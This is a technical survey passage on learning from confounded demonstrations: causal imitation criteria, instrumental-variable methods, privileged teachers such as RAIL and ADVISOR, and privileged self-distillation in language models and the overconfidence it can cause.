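*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* computes its shaping hints by extending the upper bound to tasks with many steps, and requires only a known maximum reward. In its example of a walking robot, the true value is 5.5 when the robot is stable and 5.0 when it is unstable. Standard estimates from a skilled demonstrator's log are 10 for both, because that demonstrator could sense which step size would restore balance. Estimates from a poor demonstrator's log are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, so hints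 based on them would punish the robot for being stable. The upper bounds of 9.5 and 9.0 are too high, but the difference between them is correct, and the hints depend on that difference.

In simulated grids with wind and lava, one demonstrator took a risky short cut only when there was no wind, but the log did not record the wind. Ordinary estimates drew the learner towards the short cut and slowed it down, while the bounds led it to the safe route. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* sets up a similar test with a simulated hopping robot, where only the demonstrator can see the angle of the thigh joint.

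Logs can also supply equations instead of bounds. Tennenholtz, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Bandits with Partially Observable Confounded Data*, assume that the reward of each action is a weighted sum of $d$ features, of which the log contains $L$. Unlike the other agents in this section, theirs sees all the features once it is in use. With two features and one in the log, fitting rewards to the recorded feature gives a slope that converges to

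$$b = w_1 + k\,w_2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the true weights and $k$ describes how the hidden feature varies with the recorded one in the cases where someone chose this action. If $k$ is known, only one weight remains to be learned. In general, the number of unknown weights per action falls from $d$ to $d-L$, and the regret bound shrinks in proportion.

To estimate $k$, the agent has to ask whoever made the logged decisions what they would do in new cases. In a hospital, the original clinicians would have to cooperate. The analysis also assumes that the logs are practically unlimited and that cases have the same distribution in the logs as in use. Under a context shift, the agent would combine a slope from the old population with a $k$ from the new one, and more data would not correct the resulting error.

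In *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, Wang, Yang and Wang (2020) study an agent that never sees the hidden factor, which the environment redraws at every step. Learning is possible because they measure regret against the best policy that also acts without seeing the factor. By that standard, every policy in the two-armed example with swapped payoffs has zero regret.

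The first algorithm needs a log that records enough of the factor. It estimates an action's effect separately for each value of the factor, then averages these estimates, weighted by how common each value is. The second algorithm works when the log also omits the factor, but the log must record an intermediate step through which the action has its whole effect. Regret can shrink towards zero as informative logs grow, while useless logs leave it about the same as learning without them. Logs from perfect experts are poorly suited to the first algorithm because they never show what the wrong actions would do.

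None of these guarantees covers a shift in the hidden factor. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* considers a change of setting, but its method learns from logs alone, so no new rewards can reveal a wrong assumption. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) provides a safeguard when the logs come from a different environment. Its regret bound is the smaller of two terms, so uninformative logs leave the agent no worse off than learning from scratch, up to constants. An earlier method discussed in that paper has a bound with a penalty that grows with every episode, regardless of the quality of the logs. Logs from people who knew more than the agent would still need a correction for that extra knowledge.

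## Changing the expert or what is recorded

Some teams can still change how they collect demonstrations, which can solve problems that no analysis of the existing data could. For example, a hospital that plans another month of recording can add a field to its forms, and an engineer whose expert is a program can choose the program's inputs.

### Recording the missing factor

In the three-state example, one recording labelled with its context is enough to tell the expert's policy from its mirror image, because a trip to B in context $x_1$ rules out the mirror policy. With four contexts and four destinations, three labelled recordings from different contexts rule out all but one of the 24 candidate policies. Real experts make mistakes, so a dressing robot would need more labels, but it would not need the context of every old recording.

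A labelled random sample also gives an estimate of the mix of contexts in the old data. If staff match 100 randomly chosen recordings to patient files and 70 involve a tremor, the share among all the recordings is probably between 60% and 79%. That estimate is often precise enough for reweighting practice episodes.

Sometimes privacy rules forbid recording the factor, or the expert can't say what it was. The team then needs to know which other variables would do instead. A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, can answer this. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use the example of drones that film highway traffic from above. Their diagram has four variables:

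- $Z$, the speeds and positions of the cars;
- $L$, the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see;
- $X$, the driver's acceleration;
- $Y$, how well the drive goes, which nobody records.

Arrows run from $Z$ to the other three, from $L$ to $X$ and $Y$, and from $X$ to $Y$.

To apply the criterion, one deletes all arrows in the diagram that leave the action, then looks for a set of variables that the imitator can observe and that makes the action and the outcome independent. If such a set exists, the imitator can match the expert's results by copying how often the expert takes each action for each value of those variables. Otherwise, no policy computed from the data is guaranteed to match the expert in every system that fits the diagram.

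In the highway diagram, deleting the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ leaves $X$ and $Y$ connected through the tail light, so the criterion fails. Zhang and colleagues give a binary version in which the driver always succeeds and a perfect clone succeeds half the time. No other policy that sees only $Z$ does better. If the tail light influenced the driver but had no other effect on the outcome, $Z$ would be enough.

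The criterion also partly protects against context shift. Given a suitable set of variables, anything else that influenced the expert's choice affects the outcome only through that choice, so the best action stays the same if those other influences become more or less common.

The team doesn't always have to record exactly what the expert noticed. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who hears horns from cars behind and to the side. A self-driving car without a microphone can still imitate this driver if its cameras show all the cars that cause the honking. If the car has no side camera, no policy achieves more than half the driver's reward. Similarly, if a nurse judges a patient's impairment entirely from grip strength and how the arm moves, the team could record those two measurements instead of the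 diagnosis, provided the robot can measure them too.

### When a task has several actions

Checking each action separately can give the wrong answer. An example from Kumor and colleagues has two hidden coins. The expert's first action copies the first coin. A recorded signal then shows whether the coins differ, and the second action copies that signal. The task succeeds if the two actions differ exactly when the second coin shows heads. The expert always succeeds, but an imitator that can't see the first coin succeeds only half the time.

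This task passes the standard criterion for sequences of actions because the criterion treats the second action as fixed from outside. But the imitator's second action depends on the signal, which depends on the first coin. Kumor and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last action and check each earlier action with the imitator's own later choices in place. A task can also pass their version when the imitator can't copy an early action but a later action makes the mistake irrelevant. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* shows with examples that neither criterion implies the other.

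Computing this for a task with a thousand steps is impractical, so Tagor and colleagues analyse a short version of the task and shift the resulting set of variables step by step through the full episode. This is valid if hidden influences reach back only a limited number of steps and the causal structure is the same at every step. A context that lasts for the whole episode violates the first condition because it links the first step to the last. Their method therefore suits passing disturbances better than lasting contexts such as a patient's impairment.

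Their experiments also show that recording more can do harm. In the maze with the wind-deflected compass, the criterion excludes the compass. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal after the wind changed, for four imitation algorithms with and without the compass.

| Maze | Expert | With compass | Without compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 88% | 0% for all four | 74% to 91% |
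| Large | 56% | 0% for all four | 7% to 59% |

Before the wind changed, the imitators with the compass did about as well as the others, and sometimes better, so tests under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem. The robot's orientation was still missing, so the criterion for exact imitation did not hold, but the good results show that leaving out a misleading variable can help even without that guarantee.

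Engineers can test some of a diagram's implications, such as two recorded variables being independent given a third. But they can't test the assumption that usually matters most, that there are no hidden common causes, so they have to ask people who know the task.

### Using an instrument to remove a disturbance

Adding a column is impossible if nobody observed the factor. Suppose gusts of wind push a drone off course and also jolt its controls. The recorded actions then include the jolts, and a clone would learn to reproduce them.

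In a small example, the pilot's rule is to correct by half the current drift. The current drift is the earlier drift plus the gust, and the recorded correction is the intended correction plus the gust. The example has four equally common cases.

| Earlier drift | Gust | Current drift | Intended correction | Recorded correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
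| 5 | +1 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Regressing the recorded correction on the current drift gives a slope of 1, twice the pilot's. Two-stage regression avoids this error:

1. Predict the current drift from the earlier drift. The predictions are 3 and 5.
2. Regress the recorded correction on these predictions. The average correction is 1.5 in the first pair and 2.5 in the second, so the slope is $(2.5 - 1.5)/(5 - 3) = 0.5$.

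This recovers the pilot's rule because the gusts cancel out within each pair. The earlier drift is an instrument, meaning that it predicts the current state, affects the action only through that state, and is independent of the disturbance. The idea comes from economics. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Their prices and sales both rise during holidays, which makes it look as if higher prices attract customers. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they affect sales only through the ticket price.

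An instrument fails if the disturbance lasts too long. Suppose the gusts had already begun when the earlier drift was measured, so that a drift of 3 comes with a gust of −1 three times out of four, and a drift of 5 comes with a gust of +1 just as often. Two-stage regression then gives a slope of 0.83.

*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) addresses such persistent disturbances. Earlier methods always used the immediately preceding state as the instrument. Zeng and colleagues test states further back until one passes. For each candidate state, they fit a policy whose errors average zero at every value of that state, then check whether the errors are fully independent of it.

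In the example with short gusts, the errors are −1 and +1 equally often after either earlier drift, so the candidate passes. With longer gusts, the errors after a drift of 3 are −1/3 three times out of four and +1 otherwise. After a drift of 5, they are +1/3 three times out of four and −1 otherwise. The errors average zero in both cases, but their distributions differ, so the candidate fails.

Zeng and colleagues prove that in a linear system with Gaussian noise, every candidate passes the test, valid or not. In three simulated control tasks, the test eventually picked the right state more than 80% of the time for every type of disturbance they tried. The resulting policies beat cloning and the earlier instrument methods even when there was no disturbance, so removing the disturbance may not explain the whole advantage.

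### Separating the expert's knowledge from noise

Some recordings contain both a disturbance and a factor that only the expert saw, like the operating costs and the seasonal demand in airline pricing. Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^{\varepsilon}_t,$$

where $u^o_t$ is what only the expert saw and $u^{\varepsilon}_t$ is noise with an average of zero. If the noise at one moment is independent of the noise $k$ steps earlier, the history up to that earlier point, $h_{t-k}$, can serve as the instrument. The learner looks for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

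$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0.$$

The algorithm first learns to generate plausible continuations of the older history. It then trains the policy to predict the expert's action from these generated histories, which don't contain the actual noise.

The test of the method used simulated ticket pricing, with 40 recorded runs of 500 steps. Plain clones, with or without access to history, did about as badly as a random policy. A method that removed the cost noise but ignored the season earned some reward, and the new algorithm came closest to the expert. Its lead almost disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because the season changed about every 30 steps and older history held little information about it.

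Shao and colleagues also bound the reward lost over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi_h) \;\leq\; T^2\left(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in solving the equation above, $\nu$ is larger for weaker instruments, and $c$ measures how sensitive the noise distribution is to small changes in the action. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much of what the expert saw can't be inferred from the history. More data can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed $T$, so for 500 steps the bound is informative only if $\delta$ is below 0.001.

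The method also doesn't prevent latching, because its target is the expert's average action given a history that includes the expert's own past actions.

Shao and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit every setting, especially healthcare, where hidden factors often do more than add noise to the action. Researchers generally can't confirm from the data how long the noise lasts. For the dressing robot, instruments could help with an unnoticed vibration in the equipment, but they can't recover the impairment that the nurse saw.

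### Choosing an expert that knows less

An expert who doesn't know a patient's impairment has to test the patient's arm to find out, and the expert's demonstrations can teach an agent to do the same.

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) compares experts for a simulated clinic with four doctors and about 100 calls a day. The program must assign or reject each patient during the call, and urgent patients tend to call late. The penalty is 200 points for rejecting an urgent patient and 50 for rejecting a routine one. One expert was given every future call. The others planned for either a single possible future or 30 randomly generated ones. Each student learned from about 400,000 expert decisions, without access to future calls.

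| Expert | Expert's cost | Student's cost | Student's cost with interactive querying | Urgent patients rejected by first student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all future calls | 1,299 | 2,137 | 1,957 | 15.0% |
| Plans for one future | not reported | 1,962 | 1,943 | 11.4% |
| Plans for 30 futures | 1,647 | 1,679 | 1,674 | 6.0% |

The student trained on the best expert performed worst. That expert could fill the schedule on days when it knew that no urgent patient would call, but its student couldn't tell those days from others. Interactive querying with DAgger helped this student most, reducing its cost by 8.5%, but the student still did much worse than the students of the expert that considered 30 futures.

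The better demonstrations took almost 24 hours of computing time, compared with half an hour. Planning for only five futures took less than four hours and achieved most of the improvement, giving a student with a cost of 1,758.

*Racing the Clock* (Meher, He et al., 2026) reports a similar reversal in robots that search a home for objects, such as chairs, with a limited number of actions. The object-level expert had the location of every target. The room-level expert had information about how the rooms it had seen were connected and what such rooms usually contain, but not about what was in rooms it hadn't entered. The students used the same vision-language model and the same number of training records. The table gives the share of reachable targets found in 100 test episodes per action budget.

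| Actions allowed | Object-level expert | Its student | Room-level expert | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.3% | 28.3% | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 45.0% | 91.6% | 58.0% |
| 800 | 100% | 58.6% | 97.1% | 64.5% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 65.5% | 98.0% | 72.7% |

This evidence is weaker than that from the clinic study. The 95% intervals of the two students overlap at every budget, and all the test episodes come from ten homes. The experts also differed in how they planned and moved, so the difference in knowledge may not explain the whole result. Meher and colleagues suggest testing a room-level expert that knows what every room contains, which would help separate these causes.

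Limiting what the expert knows does not by itself help the student. A third expert headed for unexplored areas, and its student found 44.5% of targets with 400 actions, well below the student trained on the room-level expert. Meher and colleagues suggest giving the expert any information the student can perceive or learn from data, but withholding what the student can discover only by acting.

A team can limit what human experts see, even though the experts can't forget what they already know. A nurse who hasn't met the patient could operate the dressing robot remotely, using only its camera and force readings. The demonstrations would probably be slower and clumsier, but they would show how to find out that an arm is trembling from the information the robot has.

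### Training a teacher that the student can copy

If the expert is itself a trained program, engineers can make it imitable during training. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, do this by training the teacher to act only on information that it shares with the student. Each round has three steps:

1. The teacher acts, and the program records what both the teacher and the student would observe at each moment.
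2. Two neural networks, called encoders, learn to turn these observations into codes. The two codes for the same moment should match, and codes for different moments should differ.
3. The teacher's policy learns from rewards using its codes, while the encoders stay fixed.

At deployment, the student uses the same policy with its own encoder. The encoders must stay fixed in the third step, because the rewards would otherwise push private information back into the codes.

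In one test, Corners, the agent must reach one of the four corners of a nine-by-nine grid, and only the teacher can see which one. An ordinary teacher walks straight to the target, which the student can't copy, while a RAIL teacher has to search for it. A network trained to predict the target corner from the teacher's codes was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, although the codes revealed the agent's own position perfectly.

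The table gives the students' success rates in three tasks, averaged over five training runs. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the cells in front of it. In CollectHealth, it navigates a three-dimensional room. SITT, an earlier method, penalises the teacher for actions that the student can't match. The last column gives the results for a student that learned from rewards without a teacher.

| Task | Cloning | DAgger | SITT | RAIL | No teacher |
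|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 24% | 38% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision | 12% | 15% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth | 28% | 84% | 49% | 98% | 78% |

When the students received the teacher's observations, all the older methods nearly matched the teacher, which is evidence that missing information caused their failures. When Mammadov and colleagues let the rewards change the encoders, the teacher still solved Corners every time, but the student's success rate fell to 28%.

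RAIL needs a reward and paired observations, so it suits simulators better than recordings of nurses. It also has no formal guarantee. In two of the three tasks, a student without a teacher did equally well, so a developer should try training without one first. The codes also keep only what the student's current observation contains. A single reading may not reveal a tremor, so the dressing robot's observation would have to include recent history.

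### Imitating only where the agent could know

Instead of changing the expert, a team can change when the agent listens to it. Weihs, Jain and colleagues proposed this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2021), with a method called ADVISOR. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, using only what the agent can observe. Where this policy reproduces the expert's choice, the agent evidently has the information it needs. Where it can't, the expert probably used something hidden. The agent's training loss in each situation $s$ combines imitation with reinforcement learning:

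$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + \left(1-w(s)\right) L_{\text{reward}}.$$

The weight $w(s)$ is close to 1 where the auxiliary policy agrees with the expert and falls as they diverge.

In the dressing task, a nurse moves the gripper to the sleeve in the same way for every patient. The auxiliary policy learns this movement exactly, so the agent imitates the nurse. When the nurse chooses between a slow and a fast pull, the auxiliary policy can only predict 70% slow and 30% fast. The weight on imitation then falls, and the agent relies on the reward to decide how to pull, or whether to test the arm first.

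The auxiliary policy works as a test because, as Meher and colleagues note, even the best clone can only average over what it cannot determine from its history. Where the clone differs from the expert by more than ordinary training error would explain, hidden information mattered.

The test can be wrong in both directions. If the expert chooses between two equally good actions by private habit, the auxiliary policy can't predict the choice, and the agent ignores harmless advice, which only slows learning. It is more serious if the auxiliary policy sees the expert's past actions, because it may then predict the next one without having learned anything about the context that would help the agent. Developers should therefore measure agreement in the agent's own episodes, which requires an expert who can answer questions about them.

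Later methods combine the expert and the reward differently. COSIL (2022) rewards the student for staying close to the expert throughout the task. In the RAIL experiments by Mammadov and colleagues, it succeeded in 28% of Corners episodes, 8% in CollectHealth and none in TunnelVision, much worse than learning without an expert. They fixed how closely the student should follow the expert, so careful tuning might improve these results, and they did not test ADVISOR. Other work lets the student decide when to ask the expert, but much recent research, including SITT and RAIL, has moved towards changing the expert.

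Without a reward, the learner has no other training signal to follow when the imitation weight falls. Disagreement between the expert and a clone can still serve as a warning. A hospital could let the robot move the gripper by itself but require a nurse to choose the pull.

### Costs and assumptions

The options differ in what they cost and in how far a team can check that they will work.

| Option | Main cost | What a team can check | What it has to assume |
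|---|---|---|---|
| Record the factor or a substitute | Staff time and permission to store the data | Whether the expert's choices still vary between cases that look alike | That no other hidden factor affects both action and outcome |
| Use an instrument | Analysis, and recordings long enough to supply one | Whether the earlier state predicts the current one, and sometimes whether it is independent of the disturbance | How long the disturbance lasts, and that it only adds to the action |
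| Restrict or retrain the expert | Computing time or weaker demonstrations | The student's results, and whether private information remains in its inputs | That the simulator or test cases resemble real use |
| Imitate selectively | A reward, practice, and an expert who answers questions | Agreement with the expert in the agent's own episodes | That the reward measures what people want |

For recordings of human experts, the best first step is usually to label the hidden context in a small random sample. This costs little and can show whether the expert's choices depended on the context. If they did, and the agent will see the context in use, the team can record it from then on. If the agent won't see it, more labels can't make up for the missing information, and the team should collect demonstrations from people who have only the agent's information. An instrumental variable is worth trying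 when the remaining variation looks like noise and a specialist can say how long that noise lasts.

Restricting an expert's information is easier to justify when the expert is simulated, because the team can measure the student's performance directly. The clinic study shows why the team should choose the expert by the student's performance. If the experts had been ranked by their own costs, the one that knew every future call would have ranked first.

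## Training language models from a teacher that sees more

In privileged self-distillation, one copy of a language model acts as the expert, or teacher, for another copy, the student. The teacher's prompt contains extra information, such as the worked solution to a maths problem, feedback on an earlier attempt or an enlarged crop of an image. The student does not see this information. It writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. Many research groups worked on this method in 2026, usually under the name on-policy self-distillation.

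The teacher does not write an answer of its own. It goes through the student's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for every possible next token. If $s$ is the student's prompt, $z$ the privileged information and $y$ the student's answer of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(q(\cdot \mid s,z,y_{<t}),\; p(\cdot\mid s,y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

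where $p$ is the student, $q$ is the teacher and $D$ is a measure of mismatch such as the KL divergence.

Like DAgger, this method removes state shift and avoids latching, because the teacher gives feedback on the student's own answers. But training doesn't add the privileged information to the prompt, so the student will still lack it when deployed.

### Splitting the loss

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, build on the analysis behind ADVISOR to separate what training can fix from what it can't. Suppose the student cannot tell several cases apart. The teacher can, and gives the next token the distribution $q_z$, which depends on $z$. Let $\bar q$ be the average of $q_z$ over those cases. For any student $p$,

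$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_z\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}\sum_a q_z(a)\log\frac{q_z(a)}{\bar q(a)}+\mathbb{E}\sum_a q_z(a)\log\frac{\bar q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The last logarithm does not depend on $z$, so averaging over $z$ turns the $q_z$ in front of it into $\bar q$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_z\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_z\,\|\,\bar q)}_{\text{observation residual}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)}_{\text{fitting error}}.$$

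The residual does not contain $p$, so a larger student or longer training cannot reduce it. It is zero only if the teacher gives the same distribution in all the cases that the student cannot tell apart. The student does best by outputting the average $\bar q$. The clone that pulled slowly for 70% of patients did this, so its fitting error was zero and all of its remaining loss was residual.

Averaging preserves what the teacher does in every case, so if the teacher always sounds confident, the student learns that tone in full. But when the teacher's answer depends on a detail the student can't see, the student learns a blend of answers.

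### How the choice of loss can create overconfidence

Suppose two equally common prompts look the same to the student. The teacher answers "yes" with probability 0.99 for one and 0.4 for the other. The divergence in the split above is the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q_z\,\|\,p)$. Minimizing it trains the student to answer "yes" with the average of the two probabilities, 0.695, and leaves a residual of 0.25 nats.

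Some methods use the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_z)$, whose best student is a normalised geometric mean:

$$p(a) \propto \exp\left(\mathbb{E}\log q_z(a)\right).$$

With two possible answers, this averages the log odds. The teacher's odds of "yes" are 99 to 1 and 2 to 3, so the student's odds are $\sqrt{99 \times 2/3} \approx 8.1$ to 1, a probability of about 0.89. If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, "yes" is right 69.5% of the time, so the student is overconfident even though training reached its optimum.

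The reverse KL favours whichever case the teacher is surer about, so it can exaggerate a "no" as well. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.01 and 0.6, the student would learn 0.11 instead of the average, 0.305. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that Dai and colleagues use, also pushes the average towards 0 or 1. If the teacher is always certain and says "yes" in 70% of the cases that look alike to the student, the student learns 0.82.

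### Students that stopped looking

Dai and colleagues studied models that answer questions about small details in large images. During training, the teacher sees an enlarged crop around the detail, while the student sees the whole image. The detail fills a median of 1.1% of the student's image tokens and 68% of the teacher's. Seeing the crop raises the untrained model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 50.6% to 77.2%.

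The researchers tested students that four other groups had released, all trained from the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. The test had 815 pairs of claims about images, one true and one false. The untrained model affirmed 35% of the false claims, and the students affirmed 14 to 28 percentage points more. The students also affirmed 14 to 24 points more of the true claims, and became no better at telling the two apart. This fits the split, because a student that can't distinguish two claims must give both the same probability of "yes". When the researchers asked what an image contained without supplying one, released students answered "yes" 32% to 93% of the time, compared with at most 3% for the untrained models.

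The four students also used the zoom tool less often than the untrained model, calling it on only 7% to 59% of questions, while the untrained model called it on every one. When forced to zoom, the students still picked the right detail about three times in four, so they had not lost the skill.

The teacher already has the crop, so it never zooms in, just as an expert who already knows a patient's impairment never tests the arm. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a player names the side of a hidden coin and gets a reward of 1 for being right. A teacher that knows the side answers at once and gets 1. If looking at the coin reduces the reward by 0.1, a student that looks first gets 0.9, and one that guesses gets 0.5 on average. The student should look, but it can't learn to do so from the teacher's examples, even if some are given more weight, because none of them includes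 looking.

### Training the student to fetch the missing view

The method that Dai and colleagues propose, LEAP, trains three decisions with separate signals:

- When to look: the student answers each training question several times without zooming. Training makes a zoom more likely on the questions it often gets wrong than on the ones it gets right.
- Where to look: the student picks a region and receives a reward for its overlap with the teacher's crop.
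- What to answer: the student matches the teacher's predictions, adjusted to emphasise what the crop changed compared with a blank image.

These signals need no new labels, since the training data already contain the right answers and the position of each crop. The table compares the 4B models by their average accuracy over six benchmarks. The last column shows how accuracy on two of these benchmarks changes when the model may decide whether to call its zoom tool.

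| Model | Accuracy | False claims affirmed | Questions with a zoom | Effect of the zoom tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70.5% | 35% | 100% | +9.5 points |
| Vision-OPD | 76.8% | 53% | 50% | −6.3 |
| VAD | 79.1% | 61% | 59% | −2.1 |
| OPD-Aha | 80.5% | 49% | 23% | −2.4 |
| OPD-V | 77.4% | 63% | 7% | −7.1 |
| LEAP | 82.2% | 45% | 87% | +0.8 |

LEAP's lead over the best earlier method is 1.7 points at this size and 0.8 points for the 9B models. Part of its gain comes from zooming at test time, since the untrained model reaches 75.4% when it follows the same zooming procedure. On one benchmark of small details, LEAP scored 69.6% with the views it chose and 69.5% when given the correct crop, so choosing better views would hardly have helped. Its bias towards answering "yes" is smaller than the other students' but still 10 points above the untrained model's.

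The student needed both of the new signals. It called the zoom tool on 33% of questions when trained only on where to look, and on 2% when trained only on when to look. Rewarding correct answers worked worse than rewarding overlap. With the reward for correct answers, 54% of the correct answers that followed a zoom came after the student had looked in the wrong place, compared with 18% for LEAP. The whole image stays visible after a zoom, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the student found the detail.

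Dai and colleagues also trained students from an unadjusted teacher with different losses. The students affirmed 46% of the false claims with the forward KL, 41% with Jensen–Shannon and 40% with the reverse KL, compared with 35% before training. Jensen–Shannon and the reverse KL, which sharpen the average, did slightly better than the forward KL, which doesn't. The overconfidence in the two-prompt example is therefore possible but does not explain the bias in these models. One reason may be that the reverse KL also exaggerates confident "no" answers, which this test doesn't count as errors.

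LEAP depends on the crop being part of the student's own image. A dressing robot could similarly learn to test a patient's arm before pulling.

### Stated confidence

A teacher that has the solution gives high confidence on nearly every problem, and the student easily picks up that confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that end each answer with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85". The loss covers those tokens too, so training pushes the student to copy the teacher's near-certainty.

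They prove three propositions:

- If the privileged information helps to predict whether an answer is right, nothing computed from the prompt alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success. The best estimate from the prompt is the student's own success rate, and the remaining squared error is the variance of the teacher's chance of success.
- The teacher's answers are on average less varied than answers based on the prompt alone.
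- If the privileged information raises the chance of success, the teacher's success rate overstates the student's.

The third follows almost directly from its assumption, but it describes a real danger. If a student solves half the problems of some type, and a teacher with the solutions solves 95%, then a student that copies the teacher's confidence will state 0.95 when it should state 0.5.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude from the second that the student must lose its own uncertainty. Whether it does depends on the training loss. In the two-prompt example, the teacher's distributions have an average entropy of 0.36 nats. The student trained with the forward KL has an entropy of 0.62 nats, and the one trained with the reverse KL has 0.35. The concern is reasonable for the methods they study, which use the reverse KL.

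The paper's results contradict its main empirical claim, which is that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence, measured as average stated confidence minus accuracy. The table gives the stated confidence, with the gap to accuracy in brackets. SDFT adds a demonstration to the teacher's prompt, and SDPO adds feedback or a successful attempt.

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
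|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 89.7% (58.7) | 97.2% (48.1) | 93.5% (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1% (32.4) | 99.6% (32.0) | 97.3% (31.1) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science questions | 83.1% (49.3) | 88.2% (43.0) | 94.9% (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 91.1% (36.7) | 98.1% (30.5) | 98.5% (30.5) |

Stated confidence rises in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rises more, so the gap between them shrinks each time. On science questions, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 80.6%, while its stated confidence rose by less than four points because it was already close to 100%.

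A fairer test would compare distillation with training that raises accuracy without a privileged teacher. Zhang, Peng and colleagues report results for one such method, GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning to reward right answers. They measure calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence. SDPO had a lower calibration error than GRPO in three of the four settings. I think these results show that distilled models remain badly overconfident, but not that the privileged teacher is the cause.

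Distillation can also make stated confidence less informative. On tool use, Qwen3-8B after SDFT stated an average confidence of 99.6% but was right 67.6% of the time. It gave almost every answer the same confidence, so the chance that a right answer got strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09. This chance also fell in one other SDFT comparison but rose in the remaining two.

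The proposed remedy, calibration-aware distillation (CaOPD), changes only the confidence target. For each training prompt, the student writes several answers and a program grades them. If five of eight are right, 0.625 replaces the stated confidence in both the student's answer and the text the teacher sees. Distillation then continues as before. The student still learns how to answer from a teacher that has the solution, but its stated confidence is trained to match its own success rate.

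This reduced calibration error in all eight comparisons with ordinary distillation, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the error fell from 0.298 to 0.133 with SDPO and from 0.321 to 0.228 with SDFT. With SDFT, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only −0.7 points, so the remaining error comes from overconfident and underconfident answers that cancel out in the average. On science questions with the same model, two reinforcement learning methods that penalise poor calibration reached only 66% and 62% accuracy, compared with 80% for CaOPD. CaOPD needs a way to grade answers, which may not exist for open-ended advice.

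### Swapping the hidden solution

Several papers from August to November 2026 question whether the student learns anything from the hidden solution. A worked solution in the teacher's prompt supplies the answer, but it is also an example of mathematical writing that may change the teacher's style.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, separated the two by giving the teacher the solution to an unrelated problem and telling it that this was not a hint. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on three mathematics competitions. In eight of nine comparisons, the students whose teacher saw an unrelated solution scored highest. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen3-8B scored 28.5% before training, 45.0% after training with matching solutions and 55.8% after training with unrelated ones.

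They then varied the teacher's extra text for Qwen3-4B. The table gives the student's accuracy on the same competition.

| Extra text in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 23.2% |
| None | 1.2% |
| The final answer only | 18.7% |
| The solution to the problem | 30.8% |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 31.5% |
| One algebra solution, the same every time | 35.8% |
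| That algebra solution with an error added | 36.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| A solution to "1 + 1" | 5.2% |

The student could clearly improve without the teacher seeing the solution to the problem at hand. The choice of text still mattered, because the student ended up worse than before training when the teacher saw physics solutions or a trivial sum. Each figure comes from a single training run and a test of 30 problems, so differences of a few points between the successful versions mean little.

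Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, measured more directly how much the solution contributes. They wrote six versions of the reference text for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning, and compared teachers given each version with a teacher given no reference. The teacher without a reference still differed from the student because it used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student practised without it.

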